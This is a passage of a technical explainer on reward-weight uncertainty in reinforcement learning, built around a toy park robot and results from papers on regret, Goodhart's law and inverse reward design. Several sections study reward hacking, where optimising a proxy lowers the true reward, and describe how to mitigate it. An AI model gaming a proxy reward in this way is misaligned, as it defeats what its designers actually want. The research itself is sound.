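Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy's poster *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis* includes a chart that a doctor could use to advise a patient. For a patient in a given state, the chart gives the range of weightings for which each treatment is optimal. In the example, treatments 9 and 6 divide the range between them. The doctor can tell the patient to take treatment 9 if they would give up at most 7 points of symptom reduction for 1 point of better functioning. If the two weights add up to 1, this means a weight on functioning of at most 7/8. The patient only has to say whether they would give up more than 7 points. The 7-point limit is estimated from a limited number of patients, so a patient close to it shouldn't treat it as exact.

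A chart of first treatments can also show the same treatment in two separate ranges. Suppose treatment X leaves a later choice between two follow-ups, one scoring 10 on symptoms and 0 on functioning, and the other scoring 0 on symptoms and 10 on functioning. Treatment Y scores 6 on both. If the weights add up to 1, Y is best when the weight on functioning is between 0.4 and 0.6, and X is best on either side. The region for each complete plan is convex, but X is the first step of two plans. A doctor who reported a single range for X, from its lowest weight to its highest, would wrongly recommend X to patients whose weight on functioning is between 0.4 and 0.6.

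### What a sensitivity report should contain

For the robot with weights of 1 and 1.5, a useful report fits in a small table:

| Behaviour | Steps | Grass cells | Weight changes that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route B (present) | 6 | 1 | – |
| Route C | 9 | 0 | Grass weight +100%, or step weight −50%, or both off by 33% |
| Route A | 4 | 4 | Grass weight −56%, or step weight +125%, or both off by 38% |

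The table gives the nearest boundaries, the behaviour beyond each and the feature counts on both sides. If both weights are uncertain, the boundary with C is closer. If only the grass weight is uncertain, the boundary with A is closer, since the weight has to fall by 0.83 to reach it but rise by 1.5 to reach the boundary with C. Crossing into C's region adds three steps, while crossing into A's region quadruples the trampled grass, so the gardener may worry more about a grass weight that is too low.

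Machine learning papers usually report the average score at a few values of each weight instead, retraining the model for each value. In the park, if the score were the share of crossings that reach the other gate, it would be 100% for every weight, because all the routes get there. It would not show the robot switching from trampling four cells to trampling none.

In *ProSR*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) report a sweep of this kind that is better than most. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that handles images and text, to answer questions about the positions of objects. The reward gave points for a correct answer and the right format, and subtracted two penalties, each with a weight of 0.1. The first penalty applies when the model gives the same answer with a blank image as with the real one and its uncertainty follows a very similar pattern while it reasons. The second applies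 when the model's uncertainty rises again near the end of its reasoning. They halved and doubled one weight at a time, and reported how often the penalised faults occurred as well as the average score on five benchmarks. The table below also includes results from a separate test in which they removed one penalty.

| Penalty that varies | Weight | Average score | How often the fault occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
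| Same answer with a blank image | 0 | 66.4 | 52.28% |
| | 0.05 | 68.5 | 35.64% |
| | 0.1 | 69.3 | 33.79% |
| | 0.2 | 69.0 | 34.51% |
| Late rise in uncertainty | 0 | 67.1 | 10.84% |
| | 0.05 | 68.8 | 1.86% |
| | 0.1 | 69.3 | 0.17% |
| | 0.2 | 69.1 | 0.49% |

The average score varies only between 68.5 and 69.3 for weights from 0.05 to 0.2, and Li, Wan and colleagues conclude that the method is reasonably stable. The score supports this, but the behaviour changes more. Halving the weight on late rises makes them about eleven times as common, while the score drops by half a point. The rows with a weight of zero also show that most of the change happens below 0.05, outside the range of the sweep. Finding out how small the penalties can be would require testing more weights in that range.

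The differences at the top of the range may be mostly noise. As with grass in the park, raising the weight on a penalty never makes an exactly optimal policy incur more of it. Here, though, doubling either weight from 0.1 to 0.2 made the fault it penalises slightly more common. This isn't a strict contradiction, because the rates are not quite the same quantities as the penalties, but it suggests that imperfect training and measurement matter about as much as the weights in this range. The rates come from 480 questions, so one question is 0.21%. The late-rise rate of 0.17% is less than one question, presumably because it is an average over several passes, and 1.86% is about nine questions. The table also gives only one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs.

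The sweep has the same weakness as allowable ranges, since it never changes both weights together. At weights of 1 and 1.5, the robot stays on route B if we halve the grass weight or double the step weight, but takes route A across the lawn if we do both.

For a language model, a sweep may be the only practical option, because the model has far too many states for anyone to write down the inequalities. Each extra row of the sweep needs at least one pass through the reinforcement learning data, which took about 1,312 GPU hours in the *ProSR* experiments. Because this limits the number of rows, the researchers would probably learn more from a run with both weights halved, or from a repeat of the run at 0.1, than from another change to a single weight.

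## What a wrong weight vector costs

Suppose the gardener's true weights are 1 on steps and 2 on grass, but the designers give the robot other weights. Brown and Niekum write the robot's regret, or loss, under the true weights as

loss = w* · (μ(p*) − μ(p)),

where w* is the true weight vector, p* is the best policy for it, and p is the best policy for the weights the robot uses. Under the true weights A costs 12, B 8, C 9 and D 11, so the gardener wants route B.

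| Grass weight the robot uses | Route | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | A | 4 |
| Between 2/3 and 3 | B | 0 |
| Above 3 | C | 1 |

Brown and Niekum prove that, ties aside, a robot loses no reward if its weights are in the same region as the true ones. A robot with a grass weight of 0.7, about a third of the true value, loses nothing, while one with a grass weight of 0.65 loses 4.

Counting wrong actions is a poor substitute for measuring the loss. In Brown and Niekum's tests on random grids, giving the older teaching method ten times as many random vectors lowered the share of wrong actions by only one percentage point but cut the average loss from 1.08 to 0.56.

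### A bound on the loss

The loss jumps from 0 to 4 at r = 2/3, but only because the robot's weights are already far from the true ones there. To see this, let w be the weights the robot uses, and split the true weights into w and the error w* − w:

loss = (w* − w) · (μ(p*) − μ(p)) + w · (μ(p*) − μ(p)).

The second term can't be positive, because p is the best policy for w. Therefore

loss ≤ (w* − w) · (μ(p*) − μ(p)).

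The loss is at most the dot product of the weight error and the difference in feature counts. With true weights (1, 2) and used weights (1, 0.65), the error is (0, 1.35) and the difference between the counts of B and A is (−2, 3), so the bound is 4.05. The actual loss is 4. The bound exceeds it by 0.05, which is A's lead over B under the robot's weights. At a boundary this lead is zero and the bound is exact.

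A designer can also use the bound without knowing which routes are involved. No two routes in the park differ by more than four cells of grass, so an error of 0.05 in the grass weight reduces the return by at most 0.2. If the true weight is 0.7 and the robot uses 0.65, it takes A instead of B and loses 0.1. The loss can be larger in long processes. If a feature is between 0 and 1 at each step and γ = 0.99, two policies can differ by up to 100 in its count, so an error of 0.01 in its weight can reduce the return by as much as 1.

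So if the list of features is complete, a small error in the weights costs little, even when it changes the behaviour completely.

### What the features leave out

Now suppose the true weights are 1 and 0.7, and route B also crosses a busy footpath. The gardener would put a penalty p on that crossing, but the designers didn't list it. With p = 5, the losses are:

| Grass weight the robot uses | Route | Loss by steps and grass | Loss including the footpath |
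|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | A | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | B | 0 | 4.9 |
| 3.1 | C | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Correcting the grass weight from 0.65 to 0.7 improves the robot's route by 0.1 on the listed features. But the new route also crosses the footpath, so the gardener's net loss is p − 0.1. The bound still holds if we count the footpath as a third feature, because the error in its weight is p and the two routes differ by one crossing. Designers can't apply the bound this way if they don't know that the footpath matters.

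Inside a region, the robot's use of the footpath doesn't change. At a boundary it can change by any amount, because the old and new routes tie on a reward that counts only the listed features. This is the main reason to care about flips that look harmless by the robot's own reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show more generally that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that depends on only some of the relevant features can be arbitrarily bad (cited in Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023, *STARC*).

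### Goodhart's law

An unlisted penalty can also make a robot perform worse as it optimises better. In this example, the weights are still 1 and 0.7, p is 1, and the robot chooses among the four routes by the Boltzmann rule from earlier, with response strength b.

| b | Share of route B | Average cost by the robot's weights | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 7.40 | 7.65 |
| 2 | 44% | 6.82 | 7.26 |
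| 10 | 72% | 6.73 | 7.45 |
| 100 | Practically 100% | 6.70 | 7.70 |

At first the robot mostly learns to avoid route C, which is bad under both the true weights and its own. It then shifts from A and D to B, which is better only under its own weights. By the end it does slightly worse than a robot that picks routes at random.

Karwowski and colleagues study this pattern as Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. They call the reward that the agent optimises the "proxy". Their rewards have a separate entry for each action in each state, so nothing can be missing from the list, and a footpath penalty changes some of the entries. They work in the polytope of action frequencies described earlier.

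To compare a proxy with the true reward, they subtract from each the part that affects all policies equally, then measure the angle between the results. If each route in the park is a single action, that part is the average over the four routes. After the subtraction, the robot's reward is (0.6, 0.7, −1.6, 0.3) for A, B, C and D, the true reward is (0.85, −0.05, −1.35, 0.55), and the angle between them is about 28 degrees. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

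#### How often the true reward drops

Karwowski and colleagues generated many small problems: grids up to 14 cells wide, grids with a cliff where the agent can slip, problems with random transitions and up to 512 states, and trees. For each problem they drew two random rewards, used one as the true reward, and blended the two into ten proxies at different distances from the true reward. They computed policies under increasing optimisation pressure, using the Boltzmann rule or an entropy bonus that they gradually reduced. In 19.3% of the 30,400 results, the true reward was higher at some intermediate pressure than at the highest pressure.

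That share depends on how they drew the problems. Designers don't pick proxies by blending random numbers, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a real reward will fail. Most of the drops were small, and their sizes roughly followed an exponential distribution. But the share leaves out losses in runs where the true reward rose throughout and the final policy was still wrong.

The true reward tended to drop more when the angle between it and the proxy was larger, but the correlation was 0.29, so the angle explained only about 8% of the variation. The true reward also peaked later with closer proxies. Drops were slightly smaller for agents that discounted the future heavily. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but its correlation with the size of the drop was only −0.06. The number of states made no significant difference.

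#### Why the drop happens

A policy that acts at random lies inside the polytope. The fastest way to raise the proxy from there is to move in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90 degrees. When the path hits a wall of the polytope, it bends to follow the wall, and the new direction may lower the true reward. After each such bend, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance. Later stretches are therefore closer to right angles with the proxy, which leaves more room for the true reward to fall.

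The path ends at the corner that is optimal for the proxy. In an example with two states and two actions, where the polytope is a polygon, Karwowski and colleagues describe how the policy "snaps to a different endpoint" when the angle passes a threshold. At that point the proxy has left the region of weights that share an optimal policy with the true reward. If the proxy stays inside that region, the path ends at the true optimum and the true reward can't drop.

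They expect most training methods to follow roughly this path, but their experiments used exact planning in small problems and didn't test whether large neural networks do the same.

### Stopping before the drop

If training stops early enough, the true reward never falls. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and it works like the margin formula for weights. If the next training step would replace policy p with policy q, dividing the proxy's gain by the distance between the two policies' lists of action frequencies, and then by the length of the proxy, gives the sine of the angle the proxy would have to turn for p and q to tie. If this angle is smaller than θ, p scores higher than q under some possible true reward, so the rule stops training at p.

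They prove that for any method whose gain per unit of distance keeps falling, this is the best stopping point on the path for the worst possible true reward. In their experiments the rule prevented the drop every time, but it was expensive. These are the shares of true reward lost by stopping early, for training with the Boltzmann rule (the entropy bonus gave similar figures):

| Problem | Average loss | Median loss |
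|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 21% | 9% |
| Grids | 31% | 22% |
| Grids with a penalty-free path | 41% | 37% |
| Grids with a cliff | 44% | 42% |

The rule loses so much because it stops as soon as further training would lower the return under a single possible reward, even if it would raise the return under most of the others. Losses were smaller when θ was small. Among the runs that would have had a drop, the fitted line suggests that stopping early gave a net benefit only when the drop was more than about 21% of the gap between the worst and the best policy. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule for cases where avoiding a drop is essential. However, a designer has to estimate θ without knowing the true reward, and if the estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection.

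They also give an upper bound on the loss. With both rewards scaled to length 1, the loss is at most the diameter of the polytope minus cos θ times the distance from the starting policy to the final one. The proof assumes that the true reward rises at a rate of cos θ over that whole distance. This is correct for the first straight stretch, but the true reward can rise more slowly after a bend, so the bound seems safe only up to the first wall.

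A third result does away with the path and looks for the policy with the best worst case over all rewards within θ of the proxy. With the proxy scaled to length 1, the policy should maximise

(the part of its frequencies along the proxy) − tan θ × (the length of the part at right angles to it).

The second part adds nothing to the proxy but could hurt the true reward, so the method penalises it more heavily as θ grows. Any local maximum is also the global one, which makes the search easier. Karwowski and colleagues don't test this method. To avoid losing reward by stopping early, they also suggest getting a better estimate of the true reward whenever the rule would stop, then continuing. They prove that this eventually reaches the true optimum if the estimates keep improving.

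#### Later methods

The later paper *Correlated Proxies* (2024) keeps the idea of a worst case but replaces the angle with a correlation, which is easier to estimate. It measures how well the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy, a policy already known to be acceptable. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the reference policy gets. If the reference in the park is a robot that picks routes at random, the two rewards from the Goodhart example have a correlation of 0.89. Always taking B still counts as hacking, because it loses 7.70 in true reward, against 7.65 for the random robot. The paper proposes a penalty for moving the action frequencies away from those of the reference, and proves a lower bound on the resulting improvement in true reward.

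In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their formula for this reward amounts to the proxy minus a penalty on whatever the new policy does more often than the reference. For a robot that always takes B, the worst reward with a correlation of 0.89 is the footpath reward from the example, up to scale. By their formula, the most cautious robot drops route C and takes A on 34% of crossings, B on 36% and D on 30%. Its true cost is 7.21, which is higher than always taking A but lower than the random robot's, and it also beats the random robot under every other reward with that correlation.

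Liu and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings. In one, an agent sets pandemic rules under a proxy that omits political cost, which has a weight of 10 in the true reward. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those from the *Correlated Proxies* method. That comparison favours their method, which optimises worst-case return, and on the true reward they claim only to be competitive.

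A second version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so designers can read the worst-case weights to see where the proxy is weak. It did best when the test used the same features as training. When Liu and colleagues scored the policies with features missing from training, its performance fell, while the version without a feature list barely changed. The second version therefore protects only against errors in the weights of the listed features.

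### Measuring regret instead of weights

When the true weights are known, as in a simulation, a designer can compare learned weights with them using Skalse and colleagues' STARC measures, which include Karwowski and colleagues' angle. These measures remove the scale of each reward and the parts that don't affect how it ranks policies, then measure the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case regret. They point out that the ordinary distance between two rewards is misleading, because it is large between a reward and a scaled-up copy, which rank policies identically, and small between a tiny reward and its negative, which rank them in opposite orders.

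But "worst case" here covers any change of policy that improves the learned reward, not only a change to the best policy. The angle for the true weights (1, 2) and the learned weights (1, 0.7) is about 107 degrees if each route is a single action. It is large because a robot that moved from C to A would improve from 9 to 6.8 under the learned weights but get worse, from 9 to 12, under the true ones. This doesn't matter for a robot that always finds its best route, because both sets of weights give route B.

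Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, therefore judge learned weights by the path they produce. Earlier work on learning from people's choices used the angle between the learned and the true weights, which Wilde and colleagues turn into a weight error from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite direction). They compare it with the path error, which is the percentage by which the learned path costs more than the best one under the user's true weights. If the true grass weight is 0.7, two learned weights look like this:

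| Learned grass weight | Weight error | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.0003 | 1.5% |
| 2.9 | 0.095 | 0% |

By the first measure, 0.65 is far better, but by the second, 2.9 is. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car that shares a road with another vehicle. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the path errors clustered around a few values, even though the car's actions were continuous.

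They also use regret to choose which questions to ask. From the weight vectors that fit the user's answers so far, their method picks two whose best paths would score worst under each other's weights, and asks which path the user prefers. They compared it with an older method that picks the question expected to give the most information about the weights, using simulated users and ten questions per trial. In the first driving task, with four features, the older method learned the weights more accurately, but its paths were no better. With more driving features, the new method's typical path error was close to zero after eight questions, while the older method's was still about 5% after ten. In the third task, a mobile robot had to learn penalties or rewards for 18 areas, and the new method found the right path in nearly all trials after five questions.

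Its questions were also easier to answer in the driving tasks, because two paths with a large mutual regret differ clearly. In the first driving task, users answered correctly 94% of the time, compared with 84% for the older method. All users in these tests were simulated.

In their last test, Wilde and colleagues compared how well the two errors predict the path error in new scenes. For each of 40 random users, they generated 200 weight estimates, measured both errors in one driving scene, and then moved the other car to five new starting positions. The path error in the first scene had a correlation of 0.92 with the path error in the new ones, while the weight error had a correlation of only 0.28. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. However, a weight error below 0.01 did lead to the right path in every scene.

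For the mobile robot, neither error predicted anything. Each of its features describes one area, so a good path between two points gives little information about the areas it doesn't pass. Something similar can happen with only two features. If the true grass weight is 0.7 and the robot has learned 2, its path error in the first park is zero. In the third park, where it can walk 4 steps over 2 cells of grass or 7 steps around them, it goes around. Under the true weight, that path totals 7 instead of 5.4, a path error of 30%. Path error also depends on the features used to calculate it. If the footpath isn't one of them, a robot with a grass weight of 0.7 has a path error of zero even though it walks across the footpath every time.

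## Planning for a whole set of weights

Suppose the gardener will say only that sparing a cell of grass is worth between half a step and four steps. With a weight of 1 on steps, r can be anything from 0.5 to 4. This weight set contains both boundaries, 2/3 and 3, so A, B and C are each optimal for part of it, but the robot still has to choose one route.

### Three rules

Maximin picks the route whose worst return over the whole set of weights is highest. Minimax regret picks the route whose largest possible loss, compared with the best route for the same weights, is smallest. Expected-weight planning assigns probabilities to the weights in the set and picks the route with the highest average return. In the table, the average assumes every r from 0.5 to 4 is equally likely.

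| Route | Cost at r = 0.5 | Cost at r = 4 | Largest regret | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 20 | 11 | 13 |
| B | 6.5 | 10 | 1 | 8.25 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 6.5 | 17 | 8 | 11.75 |

Maximin picks C, which never costs more than 9. Minimax regret picks B, which costs at most 1 more than the best route for any weights in the set. B also has the lowest average cost.

Checking the two ends of the range is enough to find both worst cases. A route's cost is linear in r, so it is highest at one end. A route's regret is the convex function V minus a linear function, so it is also largest at one end. With more features, the worst cases lie at the corners of the weight set.

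If the robot may randomise, it can lower its largest regret by taking B with probability 6/7 and C with probability 1/7. Its average regret is then 6/7, or about 0.86, at both ends of the range. No mixture does better. If r is 0.5 with probability 2/7 and 4 with probability 5/7, B and C each have an average regret of 6/7, and A and D have much more. Every mixture therefore averages at least 6/7, so its regret is at least 6/7 at one of the ends. Randomising does not improve the maximin result here, because every mixture has an average cost of at least 9 at r = 4.

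Expected-weight planning is the simplest of the three, because it reduces to ordinary planning for one weight vector. A policy's feature counts don't depend on the weights, so

average of w · μ(p) over w = (average of w) · μ(p).

Only the mean matters, which is r = 2.25 here. A robot that knows r is 2.25 takes the same route as one that thinks r is either 0.5 or 4 with equal probability. This requires that the reward is linear in the weights and that the robot learns nothing more about them on the way. A robot that could ask the gardener halfway across might have a reason to keep two routes open.

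### When the rules agree

If the whole weight set lies inside the region of one policy p, all three rules pick p:

- For every weight vector in the set, p does at least as well as any other policy q. So the worst return of q can't be higher than the worst return of p, and maximin picks p.
- The regret of p is zero for every weight vector in the set, and no policy can have a regret below zero.
- Regions are convex, so the average of weight vectors from the region of p also lies in that region, and p is optimal for it.

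Apart from ties, two of the rules can disagree only if the set crosses a boundary. The rules can also all agree when the set crosses one. For example, if r ranges from 0.5 to 2.9, the set crosses the boundary at 2/3, but all three rules pick B as the best single route. The size of the minimax regret is a better test, because it is zero exactly when one policy is optimal for the entire set.

A weight set learned from optimal behaviour in one environment always passes this test in that environment. For example, a gardener who has seen the robot take B is left with exactly the values of r for which B is optimal. The rules can disagree only when someone uses the weight set in a new environment, such as the third park, where the best route changes at r = 1.5.

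### Why robust plans are often mixtures

Minimax regret can be treated as a game in which the robot picks a route and an imaginary opponent picks the weights that maximize the robot's regret. If the robot always takes B, the opponent picks r = 4, and if it always takes C, the opponent picks r = 0.5. If the robot instead randomizes between B and C with the right probabilities, its expected regret is about the same at both values of r and lower than the worst case for either route alone.

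In the park, the opponent's best choice of probabilities gives an average r of 3 (2/7 of 0.5 plus 5/7 of 4), where B and C tie. The robot's regret differs from its cost only by an amount it can't influence, so against a random r, its best route is one that is optimal for the average r. If that average were inside one region, the robot would always take that region's route, and the opponent could switch to weights under which the route does badly. The opponent's best choice therefore usually puts the average weights on a boundary, and the robot mixes the policies that tie there.

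For a single weight vector, the return is highest at a corner of the polytope of feature counts. The worst-case return over a set of weights is the minimum of several linear functions, so it can be highest partway along an edge or inside a face. Mixtures of policies reach these points. The best mixture never needs more policies than the weight set has corners, so it needs at most two when only one weight varies over a range.

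The guarantee of 6/7 is an average over the coin toss. If r is 0.5, the robot loses 0.5 on most days and 3 on one day in seven. Someone who will see only a single crossing may prefer B, which never loses more than 1.

### The minimax-regret program

Finding the best mixture for the park is a small linear program. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of routes A, B and C, and let δ be the largest regret. The program minimises δ subject to

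0.5b + 3c ≤ δ (the regret at r = 0.5)

11a + b ≤ δ (the regret at r = 4)

with a, b and c at least zero and adding up to 1. Route D can stay out, as can any policy that is optimal for no weights in the set. The opponent never needs such a policy as the benchmark for regret, and the robot never needs it in the mixture.

This version has one inequality for each corner of the weight set, which can have too many corners to list. If 50 rewards each have their own range, the set has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion. Xu and Mannor (2009) avoid listing the corners with a program that Oh and Kim restate. The program needs a list of the policies that are optimal somewhere in the set, which the traversal and related methods can produce.

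Write the weight set as all w with Gw ≤ h, where G is a table of numbers and h a list of limits. Let μ₁, μ₂, … be the counts of the policies on the list, let cⱼ be the probability of policy j in the robot's mixture, and let m = Σ cⱼμⱼ be the mixture's counts. The most that the mixture can lose against policy i is the largest value of w · (μᵢ − m) over the set. Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual of this one minimises h · zᵢ over lists zᵢ of non-negative numbers with Gᵀzᵢ = μᵢ − m, where Gᵀ is G with rows and columns exchanged. Xu and Mannor's program therefore minimises δ subject to, for every policy i on the list,

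h · zᵢ ≤ δ, Gᵀzᵢ = μᵢ − m, zᵢ ≥ 0,

with the cⱼ at least zero and adding up to 1. Everything in it is linear, but it grows with the list, which can be enormous. Xu and Mannor also prove that computing minimax regret is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

Maximin is much easier to compute than minimax regret because the opponent picks only the weights, and the robot's return is linear in them. With regret, the opponent also picks the policy to compare with, so the quantity to maximise contains the product of two unknowns, the weights and that policy's counts. The difficulty comes from the number of regions. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) shows that minimax regret takes polynomial time for any class of problems with a polynomial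 number of possibly optimal policies.

#### Adding the opponent's replies one at a time

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2009, avoid writing out every inequality. They start with a few of the opponent's possible replies, find the best plan against those, compute the opponent's best reply to that plan, and add it. In the park, this goes as follows:

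1. The robot starts with B. The opponent's best reply is r = 4, where B loses 1 to C.
2. The best plan against this reply alone is C, with no regret. The opponent's best reply is now r = 0.5, where C loses 3 to A.
3. The best plan against both replies is the 6:1 mixture of B and C, with a regret of 6/7. The opponent can't find a better reply, so the plan is optimal.

Finding the opponent's reply is the slow step. Regan and Boutilier first did this with a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. Theirs had one such variable for every state and action. Dropping the whole-number requirement made this step much faster, and the computed minimax regret was off by well under 10% on average.

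Their 2010 paper instead uses the list of possibly optimal policies and solves one small linear program per policy to find the opponent's reply. On random problems with 3 to 7 states and 5 actions, this took roughly a tenth as long as the mixed-integer version. Xu and Mannor's single large program took more than 100 seconds once the list had over 1,000 policies. Building the list then becomes the bottleneck. For problems with 64 states, the list had about 2 policies on average when the reward had two parameters and 6,116 when it had eight. Computing the longer list took more than 22 hours.

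#### Shorter lists

A partial list can be good enough. On their problems with about 10,700 regions, Oh and Kim compared their search along random lines with an early-stopping version of Regan and Boutilier's πWitness:

| Error in minimax regret | Random lines: time | Random lines: policies | πWitness: time | πWitness: policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 19 s | 575 | 147 s | 56 |
| Under 5% | 26 s | 730 | 243 s | 72 |
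| Under 1% | 33 s | 842 | Not within 20 minutes | – |

The random search is faster, but the slower search needs only about half a percent of the policies to get within 10%. Most regions therefore hardly affect the robust plan, presumably because many neighbouring policies have nearly equal returns. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier (2011) add policies to the list and remove others while a user answers questions about the reward, and their method has a provable error bound.

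Such a bound matters because a missing policy makes the plan look safer than it is. If the list for the park lacked C, the program would recommend B with probability 20/21 and A otherwise, and report a largest regret of 0.48. At r = 4, the real regret of this mixture is 1.48, which is higher than the regret of always taking B.

### A game against the weights

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire (2007) use the same kind of game to learn from an expert. Abbeel and Ng's method matches the expert's feature counts, so the learner does almost as well as the expert but also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire assume that the designer knows the sign of every weight, and define the features so that more is always better. The weights are then non-negative, and they add up to 1. The learner looks for the mixture of policies with the largest guaranteed lead over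 the expert:

v* = max over mixtures ψ of min over weights w of w · (μ(ψ) − μ(expert))

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value v* of the game is the same whichever player chooses first. If the weights are chosen first, the learner can pick the best policy for them, which does at least as well as the expert, so v* is never negative.

Suppose the gardener demonstrates route D. The best reply is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, the mixture that beat D on both features earlier. This mixture saves 0.2 steps and 0.2 cells of grass, so it beats D by 0.2 under every allowed weight vector. If the gardener demonstrates B, no mixture beats it on both features, and the learner copies it.

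The algorithm keeps one weight per feature and repeats three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the present weights.
2. Compute its feature counts.
3. Multiply each weight by a factor that is smaller the further the policy is ahead of the expert on that feature. Features on which the learner lags thus gain importance.

The result is a mixture that picks each policy found along the way with equal probability. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features. When the error in Syed and Schapire's formula is 0.1, this is about 1,040 rounds for 10 features and 2,070 for 100. In the analysis of Abbeel and Ng's method, the number of rounds grows faster than the number of features.

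Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator with three features, for collisions, leaving the road and speed:

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
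| Game method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method without an expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The game method did not copy these habits because the features already implied that collisions are bad. So the improvement comes from the designer's knowledge of the signs. When the designer is unsure of a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, v* is always zero and the learner only imitates the expert.

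Without an expert, the method becomes maximin over all non-negative weights that add up to 1. In the park, a route's worst cost is then the larger of its two counts, and maximin gives route A, with a worst cost of 4. It gave route C for the gardener's range, so the maximin route depends on the set of weights considered.

In a later version, *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), both players learn as they play, one picking policies and the other picking costs. The learner's shortfall is bounded by the sum of their regrets and the error from seeing only a limited sample of the expert's behaviour.

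### Treating a written reward as evidence

Weight sets can also come from a reward that a designer has already written. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should treat such a reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Her training map has only dirt and grass, and her reward gives no penalty for lava, so the robot drives through lava when it later encounters it.

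In a map without lava, no behaviour depends on the weight of lava, so Alice's reward shows nothing about what she thinks of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour in the training map is under the true reward. If w* is the true weight vector and μ̃ the feature counts that the written weights w̃ produce in training, then

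probability of writing w̃ given w* ∝ exp(β w* · μ̃),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over the true weights. One of their approximations has a simple interpretation: the robot pretends to have watched β demonstrations with feature counts μ̃, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on them.

Suppose the park's designers tried r = 1 in the second park only. Every r above 0.25 gives the same route there, so the robot can't rule out r = 4. In the first park, a robot that plans with r = 1 uses route B, while a robot that plans for the worst r from 0.25 to 4 uses route C.

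#### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. There were four versions:

- Side effects: the robot has a feature for lava, but lava never occurs in training.
- Reward hacking: two sensors agree about the terrain in training, but in the test, lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
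- Raw observations: there is no lava feature, and the robot sees only 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain. The designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples each of dirt, grass and target.
- Classifier: the designer trains a classifier to tell the three known terrains apart and attaches rewards to its output.

Robots that inferred the true weights and planned for the worst case entered lava in a substantially smaller share of runs than robots that took the reward literally, and they reliably avoided it in the simple versions. The results with raw observations were similar. Every method had much more trouble with the classifier, because when a map has several lava cells, there is a good chance that the classifier mistakes at least one for the target.

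The designers in these experiments were simulated, and the unfamiliar terrain was always harmful. The measure also doesn't count the drawbacks of caution, such as long detours around harmless ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot avoids good surprises too, "like a giant pot of gold".

#### Worst case per step or per route

The robot draws a sample of weight vectors from the inferred distribution and plans for the worst of them. It can choose the worst vector once for the whole route or separately at every step. Suppose a route crosses one cell of mud and one of gravel, and some sampled vectors give a penalty of 4 to mud only, while the rest give it to gravel only. The worst total penalty is 4 if the robot chooses one vector for the whole route. Choosing separately for each cell gives 8, which no single vector in the sample would produce.

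The cell-by-cell version is more pessimistic, but it was substantially more robust in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to sampling. Planning cell by cell only needs some vector in the sample to penalise lava, while planning by route needs a single vector that penalises every type of cell.

Worst-case planning also depends on the zero point of the features. Suppose we measure every route's cost relative to a fixed reference route. If the reference is A, maximin picks A when r can be anywhere from 0.5 to 4, because every other route costs more than A for some r in that range. Likewise, it picks B if the reference is B, and C if the reference is C. Maximin picks any policy that is optimal somewhere in the set if that policy is the reference. Subtracting a constant from every route's counts does not affect ordinary planning or regret.

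Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the starting state, the average counts from training, and a quantity that reflects how much reward the map offers. The training counts worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists the same kinds of options (worst cases per state or per trajectory, and comparisons with baseline features), so the choice was still open six years later.

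### Between the average and the worst case

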